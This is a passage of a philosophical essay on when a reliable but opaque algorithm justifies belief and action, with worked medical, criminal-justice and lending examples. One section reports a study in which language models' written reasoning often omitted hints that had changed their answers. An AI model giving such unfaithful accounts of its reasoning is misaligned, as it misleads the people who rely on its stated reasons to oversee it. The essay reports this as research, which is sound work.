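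This evidence cannot come from the process itself. In an example of Jonathan Vogel's, Roxanne has no reason to think that her car's fuel gauge is accurate, but believes whatever it shows. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and counts the match as a success. After many such successes, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Her investigation is worthless because she would have counted a success whatever the gauge showed. Jill would be making the same mistake if she tested the program by comparing its answers with beliefs she had taken from it.

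The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that requiring evidence of every source's reliability could leave nobody able to rely on anything, since every check would need a further check. Many philosophers conclude that some sources, such as eyesight, can justify beliefs without prior evidence that they are reliable. But this is no reason to exempt fuel gauges and programs, which people can check by other means. Roxanne could use a dipstick, and a hospital can find out what happened to its patients.

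### Durán's computational reliabilism

The philosopher Juan Durán has adapted reliabilism to algorithms. His *Beyond transparency* (2025) contrasts two definitions of justified belief in an algorithm's output. Defenders of transparency, as he describes them, require that someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm reached the output, and that the believer has reasons to think this account is correct. On his own definition, computational reliabilism, the believer is justified if and only if the output came from a reliable algorithm, meaning one whose outputs are true most of the time. He adds that for an algorithm to be reliable, people must have specified, coded and maintained it with the help of three types of "reliability indicators".

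| Type of indicator | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Accuracy, error rates, handling of data, methods with a history of success | Comparing a program's forecasts of a disease with the records of earlier patients |
| Computer-based scientific practice | Expert knowledge and accepted theory that people have built into the system | A map of known relations between genes, diseases and drugs |
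| Social construction of reliability | Debate, testing and replication in the relevant community | Other doctors' objections to a drug that the system recommends |

Durán illustrates all three with BenevolentAI, a system that combines biomedical data and research papers. It drew on a map of relations between genes, diseases and drugs. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers used the system to pick out baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment. Other scientists then warned that baricitinib might weaken the body's defences against other viruses, and the researchers accepted limits on when to use the drug. Durán thinks this debate was part of what made the system's outputs trustworthy.

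Indicators can also count against a system. The software of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had been tested too little and displayed cryptic error messages, and patients received overdoses. A system may be reliable in some places but not in others. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried IBM's Watson for Oncology, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. No single indicator guarantees reliability, and Durán gives no rule for weighing them.

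His definition leaves unclear whether an algorithm only has to produce mostly true outputs or whether people must also have used the right indicators. The undocumented program would justify Jill's belief in its answer in the first case, but might not in the second. Nothing in the definition requires Jill to know about the indicators. Durán's earlier manuscript, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, comes closer to requiring evidence, since it does not take an algorithm's reliability for granted and makes finding out what supports that reliability a central task. On this reading, the indicators are evidence that an algorithm is reliable, so a doctor who has never heard of them is in much the same position as Norman, unless she has good reason to trust the people who chose the program for her.

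### A high score for the wrong reason

Durán applies both definitions to a notorious program for telling criminals from other people by their faces. Wu and Zhang (2016), in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, defend the program against its critics and reprint their original study. They collected 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55. The police had supplied or published the 730 photographs of criminals, some of whom were wanted suspects, and the other 1,126 came from the internet. Their best program, a neural network, correctly labelled 89.51% of the photographs they had kept out of its training, with an AUC of 0.954.

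AUC stands for "area under the curve". A program like this gives each photograph a score, and its users label a man a criminal if his score is above a threshold they choose. A lower threshold catches more criminals but mislabels more innocent men. The curve plots the share of criminals caught against the share of innocent men mislabelled, for every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen criminal gets a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent man, counting ties as half.

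So AUC measures how well a program ranks people, whereas accuracy measures how many it labels correctly at a particular threshold. If Wu and Zhang had set the threshold so high that nobody reached it, the program would have labelled all 1,856 men non-criminal and been right about 61% of them, but its AUC would still have been 0.954. Durán mistakenly takes the AUC to mean that the program is right about 95% of the time.

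Even the correct figure is a poor guide to whether a man in the street is a criminal, since almost 40% of the photographs showed criminals. Wu and Zhang make this point themselves and oppose any practical use of the program. They assume that 0.36% of men are criminals, and that the program labels 89% of these men and 7% of all others criminal. Among 100,000 men, it would then pick out about 320 of the 360 criminals, but also about 6,975 innocent men. Only about 4.4% of the men it labelled criminal would be criminals.

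Wu and Zhang also checked whether their programs had merely memorised accidental details of a small collection. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained the programs, average accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. This is good evidence against memorisation. But random labels also break the link between a photograph's label and its source. Accuracy would therefore also have fallen if the original programs had only learned to tell police photographs from internet ones, so the result doesn't show that they had learned anything about criminals.

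Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, think the high score resulted from a difference in the photographs' sources. They showed how much such a difference can affect a score by training a simple program on 1,721 police mugshots and 1,721 photographs from another collection. The program correctly labelled 95.86% of the photographs they had held back. It also labelled as criminal 63% of 689 faces from a third collection, although they assumed that hardly any of the people pictured had criminal convictions.

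The experiment imitates a later study that used mugshots, so it doesn't prove that Wu and Zhang's network relied on the source of the photographs. Wu and Zhang had cropped the faces, evened out the lighting and added visual noise to hide traces of the cameras, and the network still labelled almost 77% of the faces correctly at the highest noise level. But noise cannot remove differences in how men pose for an official document and for a company website. Wu and Zhang's students thought that composite faces made from the non-criminal photographs looked somewhat more relaxed. Wu and Zhang also admit they could not control for social and economic status. Bowyer and colleagues suggest that a more convincing experiment would compare pairs of identical twins in which only one twin had a criminal record.

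Durán draws a stronger conclusion. He argues that the program could not justify calling anyone a criminal, however accurate it was, because it used no theory of crime and what counts as a crime varies between societies. This conclusion doesn't fit his own definition, since a program that labelled strangers correctly most of the time in fair tests would produce mostly true outputs, however poor the thinking behind it. The better objection is that nobody had good evidence that the program would be that accurate. The lack of a plausible theory matters because it gives us reason to suspect that the score reflects something other than criminality.

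The case does not count against transparency either, though Durán suggests that it does. He treats Wu and Zhang's appeal to the AUC as an attempt to justify the program by its inner workings. But they calculated the AUC by comparing the program's scores with the labels, which requires no knowledge of its inner workings. If someone had been able to see which features the program used, they might have discovered that it was responding to the source of the photographs.

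### Do we need more than reliability?

As stated, Durán's two definitions are incompatible. An astrology program with simple, public rules can satisfy the transparency definition, since anyone can follow how it reaches its forecasts, but it isn't reliable. A well-tested opaque program can satisfy the reliabilist definition but not the transparency definition. The astrology program also shows that the transparency definition is too weak, because knowing how a program reached an answer doesn't justify believing the answer unless one also has reason to think that such steps lead to the truth.

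With that addition, following the steps and testing the outputs are both ways of getting evidence that a program is reliable. An employer can learn about a carpenter by watching the work or by inspecting finished tables. The two methods can support each other, particularly since explanations sometimes reveal faults that don't show up in test scores. They conflict only if someone claims that one of them is always necessary.

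Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that an algorithm deserves trust only if its users are in a position to *know* that its outputs are correct. He holds that neither reliability nor justified true belief is enough, because knowledge requires that the outputs could not easily have been wrong and that they depend on the right features. One of his examples is a program that detects Covid-19 in chest x-rays. Its positive and negative training images came from different collections, and it learned to classify images using the space above the patients' shoulders. Even if the program is usually right, its success depends partly on how patients happen to stand.

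High accuracy can be even less informative than this. Vandenburgh points out that if 2% of patients have a disease, a program that hardly ever detects it will be right about 98% of the time. He compares such programs to the market-share evidence in the Blue Bus case, which makes a claim probable but isn't connected in the right way to the fact at issue.

The comparison supports Vandenburgh's demand for knowledge when someone wants to accept an output as settled and stop inquiring, but it is less convincing when someone has to choose under uncertainty. Even Hawthorne and Stanley, whose view he draws on, allow people to act on known chances. Jill doesn't need to know that B will cure John if she knows that the program is right often enough to make following it the better bet. But she does need to care about what the program responds to. If it relies on a feature that merely happened to accompany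 the right answer in the tests, its record may not carry over to John's case.

People can check whether a process is reliable without being able to explain how it works. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, consider whether astronomers should use opaque programs to turn patchy data from a worldwide network of radio telescopes into pictures of black holes. Astronomers cannot compare these pictures directly with the black holes themselves. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that astronomers can still show that such a program is reliable if other methods offer independent checks on its results. They see little need for programs that people can interpret where such checks exist, but they would not trust opaque programs without them.

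### How good must Jill's program be?

The values already given for the three drugs, 100 for a full cure, 80 for drug A and −1,000 for death, also show how reliable Jill's program must be. If *p* is the probability that the program has picked the right drug for John, the expected value of following it is:

100*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*) = 1,100*p* − 1,000

This is more than 80 only if *p* is greater than 1,080/1,100, or about 98.2%, the same threshold as for giving drug B without a program. If the program is right 95% of the time, following it has an expected value of 45, so Jill should give drug A. At 99.5%, the expected value is 94.5, so she should follow the program.

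She also needs evidence that the program is that good. Suppose B cures some patients and C cures others, and a laboratory test can show which drug a patient needs, but too slowly to help John. The hospital can then check the program without endangering anyone, by running it on earlier patients' records and comparing its answers with the laboratory results.

Jill can tolerate an error rate of at most 20/1,100, or about 1.8%. If the program's error rate were exactly that, the probability of *n* correct answers in a row would be (1,080/1,100)ⁿ, which is 5.02% for 163 trials and 4.93% for 164. So 164 trials without an error would give the hospital 95% statistical confidence that the error rate is below Jill's limit. A test plan that allowed one error would need 260 trials.

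"95% confidence" means that a program with an error rate at or above the limit would pass such a test no more than 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% probability that the program is good enough. Strictly speaking, Jill's choice depends on the probability, given her evidence, that the program is right about John. Suppose that before the trials she considered every error rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. By Laplace's rule, the probability of another correct answer after *n* correct answers out of *n* is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which passes her threshold after only 54 trials. If she began with strong doubts about the program, she would need more trials, perhaps more than 164. The 95% standard is a convention, useful partly because it doesn't depend on how optimistic Jill was to begin with.

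Both calculations assume that the trials are independent, that the laboratory is right, and that nobody has changed the program since. They also assume that the hospital reported every trial. If it ran several batches and showed Jill only the one without errors, the figure of 164 would mean very little. Finally, they assume that Jill has no other evidence that the program is wrong about John in particular.

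The most important assumption is that new patients resemble the tested ones. Suppose a larger test covers 1,000 patients and the program makes 15 errors, so it is right 98.5% of the time, just above Jill's threshold. Five of the errors are among the 900 patients with healthy kidneys and ten are among the 100 with kidney disease.

| Patients | Right answers | Expected value of following the program |
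|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 98.5% | 83.5 |
| 900 with healthy kidneys | 99.4% | 93.9 |
| 100 with kidney disease | 90% | −10 |

If John has kidney disease, Jill should give him drug A, even though the program is good enough for patients in general. Choosing which group's figure to use is a practical form of the generality problem. Jill should use the figure for kidney patients because she knows that John is one and that the disease appears to make a difference. But she can't keep narrowing the group until it contains only John, because the program has no record with him.

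If the original 164 trials had included nobody with kidney disease, their perfect result would give Jill little evidence about him. She would need some other reason to think that the disease doesn't affect which drug cures a patient or how well the program works. An expert on the two drugs might be able to give her one, even without understanding the program. If nobody can, Jill should give him drug A.

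## What an explanation adds to a good track record

Suppose the hospital has now tested Jill's program on many patients with kidney disease and found it reliable enough for John. Jill then has good evidence that she should follow it. An explanation of why it picked drug B for him would improve her evidence only if it helped her tell the program's right answers from its wrong ones. John may have a right to an explanation either way.

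The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have long managed without explanations of this kind, relying instead on evidence that their drugs worked. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies moods. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes his conclusion that a blanket preference for simpler programs over more accurate ones is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless patients gain something else from it. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory about how breast cancer recurs favoured removing as much tissue as possible, and it took clinical trials to show that the theory was wrong.

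In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) agree that people can reasonably trust what they don't understand, and add that understanding doesn't guarantee trust. They imagine a simple, public and otherwise fair formula for allocating donated organs that lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Everyone can understand this formula, but nobody who does will trust it. Understanding is still useful here, because patients might have gone on trusting the formula if it had been opaque.

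Critics of London doubt that programs are enough like drugs. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reports the objection that drug trial results are often assumed to hold in ordinary practice, whereas a program that did well in a trial may do badly at another hospital in the same city. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* compares programs to X-ray machines, which only specialists may operate because operators have to know how the machines can fail.

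Neither objection shows that Jill needs an explanation. If a program may not work at her hospital, the hospital can test it. But the objections do show that a program's record covers less than a drug's, so a doctor needs some way to notice when a patient falls outside it. Hatherley and colleagues add that even an accurate program may not make patients healthier, since that depends on what doctors do with its answers. An old study of pneumonia shows how serious this gap between accuracy and better health can be.

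### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, an American project compared programs that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the most accurate programs were neural networks, which adjust a large set of numbers to fit past cases. On one set of records they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact about a patient a weight and adds them up.

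The project also tried a less accurate program that produced rules people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, doctors the team consulted thought the pattern was probably real. Because asthma makes pneumonia so dangerous, hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died.

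Some invented figures show how a correct rule could have killed people:

1. The hospital sends its pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, and 5% of them die. Of its other pneumonia patients, 11% die.
2. A program trained on the hospital's records learns that patients with asthma have a 5% risk.
3. The team tests the program on records it has held back. Those patients with asthma also went to intensive care, and 5% of them died, so the program scores well.
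4. The hospital starts to send home everyone whom the program rates as low-risk, including patients with asthma.
5. Without intensive care, 20% of the patients with asthma die.

The test in step 3 was fair, but it estimated the probability of death given asthma *and the usual care*, which is 5%. To decide whom to send home, the hospital needed the probability of death given asthma *and no hospital care*, which is 20%. More records of the same kind would not have helped, because they would have contained hardly any patients with asthma whom the hospital had sent home.

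Nobody could tell what the neural networks had learned, but the team assumed that it included the same pattern. The team could have corrected the networks for asthma, but rejected them because it didn't know what else might need correcting. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received better care and so looked safer than they were. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the weight for asthma and change it.

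Caruana and colleagues later analyzed 14,199 of these patients with a newer method that graphs how each fact affects the predicted risk. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly better than the 0.843 of logistic regression and the 0.846 of random forests, an opaque method, so using a readable program did not mean giving up accuracy on these records. The graphs showed the asthma pattern again, along with lower predicted risks for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier and more aggressive care.

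In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says that the uncorrected program is good for health insurers, who want to know how many will die under the care patients actually get. It needs repair only if doctors are going to use it to choose treatments. A defender of opaque programs can reply that the mistake was to use a program for an untested purpose, and that a trial comparing patients treated with and without its advice would have exposed the problem.

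That is true, but some of the patients in the trial would have had to die first, whereas reading the rule put nobody at risk. Reading the rule worked because the doctors already knew that asthma was dangerous and how their hospitals dealt with it. They would have had much more trouble with a rule about a blood measurement that nobody understood.

### A sensible rule that harms patients

Sometimes even doctors who can read a program will see nothing wrong with it. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) imagine a medical centre that wants to give fewer patients with terminal cancer radiotherapy because of the side effects. The centre decides to treat only the patients with the longest predicted survival, using a program that bases its predictions on how fast a patient's tumour is growing. Patients with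 fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so the centre is now withholding it from the patients it would have helped.

Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy doesn't affect how many patients with slow-growing tumours survive for six months, but it raises the number of survivors with fast-growing tumours from 20 to 50.

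| Policy | Survivors with slow tumours | Survivors with fast tumours | All survivors | Program's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 80 | 50 | 130 | 0.66 |
| Treat only slow tumours | 80 | 20 | 100 | 0.80 |

Thirty more people die within six months, but the program's AUC goes up because the patients it ranked lower now do even worse, so its ranking fits the results better. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever a centre that used to treat everyone stops treating a group that benefited, provided the treatment harms nobody's chances. Their proof covers a simple case with two groups and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. Conversely, if doctors start treating the people at highest risk and the treatment works, many of those people survive and the program's AUC falls.

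A different check, comparing predicted with actual survival rates, would at least have revealed a problem here. The program gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 50% chance of surviving, and only 20% did. But van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that if a program's percentages are right both before and after doctors start using it, it has changed nobody's outcome, so it was no use for choosing treatments.

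An explanation of this program would probably have reassured the doctors, because fast-growing tumours shorten lives and a program that predicts survival should account for them. But the missing evidence was about the treatment, and no description of how the program works would have supplied it.

### Measuring reliance on the wrong features

Other programs score well by using features irrelevant to the question. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes programs that are supposed to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs but often rely on the background. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a program that could reach 99% accuracy on chest X-rays by picking up hospital watermarks that happen to go with certain diagnoses.

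Suppose 95% of the waterbirds in a collection are photographed on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. A program that classifies the birds by background alone will get 95% of similar pictures right, but it will get every duck on a lawn wrong. Pasting the same duck onto a lawn and a lake would reveal the problem, because the program's answer would change.

*Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 paper, proposes a measure for faults of this kind called the Justification Deficit, which is how much a program's confident predictions depend on causally irrelevant features. In the paper's experiments on two benchmarks with known causal structure, programs with high accuracy did not always have a low deficit. The paper concludes that standard training routinely sacrifices justification for predictive success.

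This is useful evidence about whether a good record will last. A program that relies on watermarks may fail as soon as a hospital changes its printer. It is less clear that the measure captures justification in general. A falling barometer doesn't cause a storm, but it is a good reason to expect one, because a drop in air pressure causes both. So a feature can be good evidence without being a cause, and any such measure has to allow for this.

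Outside a benchmark, someone also has to know which features are irrelevant, and people may have turned to an opaque program because they don't know enough about the subject to tell. A low deficit also wouldn't have protected the patients in either medical example, because asthma and tumour growth both affect whether people die, so neither is an irrelevant feature.

### Explanations made after the fact

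When a program is too complicated to read, its makers often add a second program to explain it. Babic and colleagues describe a common method called LIME. Suppose an opaque program refuses Steve a loan. LIME constructs a simple formula that would also refuse him and reports its weights, such as a large one for income. If the program also turns down Stacey, LIME may construct a different formula for her, because a simple formula that matches the opaque program in one case can't match it in every case.

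Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, complain that such explanations are produced after the fact, are not unique, and are not sincere, meaning that the factors given may not be the ones that led to the decision. Similarly, a prejudiced judge may write a faultless opinion, but we can't learn from it what she based her ruling on.

Even an accurate explanation may not help much. Hatherley and colleagues imagine a program that classes a patient as high-risk and highlights the parts of her breast scan that most influenced the result. A doctor who disagrees learns which parts these were, but not why they should mean that the patient is at high risk.

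Counterfactual explanations avoid some of these problems. They describe a change to a person's data that would have changed the result, as in "you would have got the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher". Such an explanation is about the program itself rather than a simplified copy, and anyone with access to the program can check it by changing the income and running the program again.

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) ask how well such explanations reveal mistakes to the people affected. The table gives one example of each kind of mistake they discuss.

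| What went wrong | Counterfactual that would help | What else the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| An employer's program rejects Kenji because of his race | He would have got the job if he had been white | Nothing more, if using race is forbidden |
| A health program wrongly gives Yaojun, a vegan, a high risk of chronic fatigue | His predicted risk would not be high if he ate meat | The knowledge that his blood disorder, thalassaemia, makes the usual worry about iron irrelevant |
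| A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong figure for her debts | She would have got the mortgage if her debts had been below a certain share of her income | The knowledge that they already are |

Counterfactuals work best for Kenji, but many of them are true of the same decision. He might also have got the job with one more year's experience, and an employer with something to hide would rather give him that explanation. Huang and Grote think he should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race even if a smaller change would also have got him the job.

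Changing one feature at a time may not reveal that a program relies on forbidden features. A program might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if both were. Two forbidden features give three combinations of changes to test, and five give 31, even if each feature has only one alternative.

Yaojun needs some medical knowledge to use the explanation. If the program is 95% accurate, he has to show that he is probably among the 5% it gets wrong. His thalassaemia gives him a good argument, because patients with it tend to have too much iron, while the pattern the program found probably comes from people with too little. A vegan who knew nothing about iron would learn from the explanation only that the program had taken his diet into account.

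Aisha could easily get an explanation that doesn't mention her debts, and then she would never discover the error. The bank would do much better to show her the figures it holds and ask whether they are right.

Huang and Grote propose letting people put several questions of their own to the program, with a case worker to help them choose. The number has to be limited because someone with unlimited questions might be able to use the answers to reconstruct the program or work out private information. The proposal would help Kenji and Yaojun. It would also help if employers and banks, which can run the program as often as they like, asked such questions themselves before deciding.

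### Do people catch more mistakes?

An explanation can contain a warning that its readers miss. In a 2023 JAMA trial by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 American clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions and chest X-rays. Without help, they were right 73.0% of the time. Some of the programs they then consulted were deliberately biased. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw pictures that highlighted the parts of the X-ray the program relied on.

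| Program | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The pictures from the biased programs should have revealed the bias, because they highlighted areas that had no bearing on the disease. But with the pictures, the clinicians recovered only about two of the eleven points they had lost, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They would have done much better if they had ignored the biased programs.

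Simpler programs don't automatically solve this. In experiments reported by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in 2021, people estimated the prices of New York flats with a program's help. Those who could see the program's whole formula were less able to notice and correct its big mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to attend to.

These experiments tested particular kinds of explanation on people who saw each case briefly. The doctors in the pneumonia project had more time, and they met to discuss one strange rule that applied to every patient with asthma. It may be easier to find a fault in a program by studying its general rules in advance than by reading its explanation for one patient during a busy shift.

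### Stated reasons and real ones

Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning in plain words before they answer. The written reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer, so they may not supply the explanation that a good track record lacks.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) discusses language models that take the correct action but explain it incorrectly, and compares this with the luck in Gettier cases such as the hacked timetable. The comparison is fair if the action was a lucky guess, but less so if the model has a reliable way of choosing actions and is merely bad at describing it, as people often are. For example, an experienced nurse may be right that a patient is about to get worse but wrong about which signs led her to think so.

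In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' stated reasoning leaves out something that influenced their answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when it saw the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it. In those cases, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 only 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the test shows that a long and orderly chain of reasoning can omit what decided the answer.

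This matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what a model relied on, such as whether it considered an applicant's race, but less to someone who can judge the reasons for herself. Suppose a model recommends a different antibiotic for Ruth's patient with the chest infection, and the stated reason is that the laboratory found resistance to the usual one. Ruth can look up the laboratory result. If it shows resistance, she has an excellent reason to change the drug, however the model reached its recommendation.

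### Answers that anyone can check

In some fields you can check an answer so thoroughly that its source hardly matters. If a stranger tells you that 8,051 is 83 times 97, you can multiply the two numbers. You don't need to know how the stranger found them or whether the stranger is usually right.

Mathematical proofs can work in the same way. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a formal version for Lean. The conjecture is about how hard it is to find even approximately good solutions to certain problems. Lean is a program that checks whether each step of a formal proof follows from the ones before. Someone who relies on Lean's check doesn't have to trust the AI system that wrote the proof. Even a system whose proofs were invalid nine times out of ten would be useful, because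 Lean would reject the invalid ones.

People still have to trust that Lean works properly and check that the formal statement expresses the conjecture, since Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. But both are much easier to examine than the inside of a large AI system, and Lean has an extensive record of its own because mathematicians use it for many proofs. Norman's 300 correct hunches only made his next one very likely to be true, whereas a checked proof shows that this particular claim follows from accepted axioms.

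A proof contains everything needed to establish its conclusion, but a prediction that a borrower will repay a loan, or that a prisoner will commit another crime if released on parole, can't be checked in the same way. Nothing in a loan file settles whether the borrower will repay, because she may lose her job next year. The bank can't always wait and see, either, because if it refuses the loan, nobody will find out whether she would have repaid it.

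Even a known result doesn't confirm a prediction about one person. If a program gives a prisoner a 30% chance of reoffending, that figure is compatible with either outcome, so one can check such percentages only over many people. People can also easily record the wrong result. Huang and Grote point out that what people want to predict often can't be measured directly, so programs predict something else, such as the cost of a patient's care instead of how much care the patient needs.

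Parts of these decisions can still be checked. A bank can confirm that it has the right income and debts for an applicant, has done the sums correctly, and has followed its own rules. Aisha needed this kind of check, which would have corrected her record but could not have shown whether she would keep up the payments.

### When an explanation is worth having

So Jill has to rely mostly on the program's record, though an explanation might improve on it. Suppose, as before, that the program is right about 95% of patients like John, which is below the 98.2% at which she should follow it. It picks drug B and gives an explanation. In the past, its explanations have looked sound to her in 90% of the cases where it was right and in 20% of those where it was wrong.

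If this explanation looks sound, the probability that the program is right about John becomes:

(0.95 × 0.9) / (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2) ≈ 98.8%

That is enough, and following the program now has an expected value of about 87, compared with 80 for drug A. If the explanation looks wrong, she should give him drug A. The explanation has improved her decision, although she still doesn't understand most of what the program does.

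Now suppose the explanation also looks sound to her in 90% of the cases where the program is wrong. The probability that the program is right stays at 95%, so she should still give John drug A. But a convincing explanation may make her feel surer than that, and if she then follows the program, she gives up an option worth 80 for one worth 45. On these figures, a sound-looking explanation should change her mind only if explanations look wrong to her in more than about 68% of the cases where the program is wrong.

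Reassurance can help even when it adds no evidence. Hatherley and colleagues cite research finding that some people refuse to follow a program even after seeing it do well, and that they are more likely to refuse if the program seems opaque to them. If Jill's program were right 99.5% of the time and she still couldn't bring herself to use it, an explanation that reassured her would benefit her patients. But it would reassure her just as well if the program were bad, so the hospital would first need to be sure the program was good.

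It can also test whether its explanations are useful. It could take the cases of earlier patients whose right drug is now known, show doctors the program's answers with the explanations, and count how many wrong answers they reject. The clinicians in the JAMA trial thought they were getting useful information about the X-rays, and only a comparison of this kind showed how little it protected them from wrong answers.

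## When a reliable algorithm decides about a person

Jill and John both want John to get well, so he has little reason to object if she follows a good enough program. But a parole board may keep a prisoner locked up to protect other people, and the prisoner may object even if the board's program is usually right.

In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to fleeing from a police officer. The judge had consulted COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely people are to commit further crimes, and it had rated Loomis a high risk. According to Stanford Rewired's *Here's How to Build Trust in Algorithms*, he received six years, largely because of the program. He challenged the decision because he wanted to know the basis for the rating, and lost. But the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which upheld the sentence in 2016, found that the judge had other, independent reasons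 for it. The court ruled that judges may consider such scores but may not let them determine a sentence.

### What reliability leaves out

Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, use COMPAS as an example of a program whose output may be good enough to believe but not to act on. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If an opaque model is reliable, people can justifiably believe its output, even though nobody can explain it.
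2. A decision with serious consequences for a person needs a moral justification as well as justified beliefs.
3. A decision has a moral justification only if the person can contest it and somebody is accountable for it.
4. An opaque model offers neither contestability nor accountability.
5. So the reliability of an opaque model is not enough to justify such a decision.

They conclude that people should surround the model with carefully designed human processes, which they call a moral "wrapper".

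Smart and colleagues take the first premise to require no independent evidence that the model is reliable. That standard is too lenient for a parole board, as it was for Jill, but the argument still works if we suppose that the board has good evidence of reliability.

The second premise is hard to deny. Suppose a board justifiably believes that a prisoner has a 30% chance of committing a violent crime if released. The board must still decide whether 30% is enough to justify keeping him in prison, and whether it may keep him at all once he has served his sentence. A more accurate estimate wouldn't help with either question, and both would arise even if the board had made the estimate without a program.

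The third premise is too strong. Babic and colleagues suggest that a random process could be a justifiable way to distribute scarce vaccines in an emergency. Someone who loses the draw can challenge the result only if the draw was rigged. Parole is different because the decision is supposed to depend on what the prisoner is like. He knows things about himself that the board does not, and he suffers if it is wrong about him. So the premise is more plausible if it covers only decisions that are meant to depend on facts about the person and that leave time for a hearing.

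The fourth premise rests on a confusion between contesting a model and contesting a decision. Smart and colleagues point out that a prisoner can't give the model new information or extenuating circumstances. A driver can't give a breathalyser these either, and few drivers know how one works, but a driver who fails the test can still ask for a blood test or show that the police had not calibrated the device. A prisoner can show that his file contains another man's conviction, that the model has a poor record with men over sixty, or that he is now too ill to hurt anyone. None of these challenges requires an explanation of the model. Opacity rules out only the objection that the model processed correct information badly.

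A person can also receive an explanation of a decision and still have no way to contest it. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes a loan applicant who learns that a lender refused her because of her short credit history and high debts. She knows the reasons, but she cannot use them to contest the refusal unless somebody has to consider her evidence.

Accountability need not disappear either, since Smart and colleagues say that people remain responsible when a model fails. An opaque model can make it hard to find out why a mistake happened, but the board can still answer for having relied on it. Smart and colleagues are therefore right that reliability is not enough, but opacity is only part of the reason, because a simple public formula would also fail their test if nobody could appeal against its results.

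### Would human review be enough?

Human review of an algorithm's decisions helps only if the reviewers notice what the algorithm has missed. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, collects evidence that they often do not. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time without help, but only 53.9% of the time with help from a program that was itself right 86% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when it disagreed with the program's.

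Some people rely on programs too much. Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job candidates with a program's help. Recruiters whose program was 85% accurate put in less effort and did worse than those whose program was 75% accurate.

Reviewers may also prefer not to know what a program is doing, so a bank that relies on them to catch discrimination may miss it. *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026) describes an experiment in which Alex Chan asked people to act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans, using a program's predictions of who would default. According to Harvard D3, people avoided explanations that might confront them with discrimination and their own pursuit of profit. Financial incentives affected how much they avoided explanations, but this effect almost vanished when Chan replaced the demographic information with arbitrary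 details.

Human review can still meet Smart and colleagues' demand if the reviewer has information that the program lacked and the power to change the result. A clerk who sees only the score has little to add. The law does not always distinguish between these two kinds of review. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to *fully* automated decisions, but most programs only make recommendations, as Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*. The EU's highest court narrowed this gap in 2023 by holding that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it.

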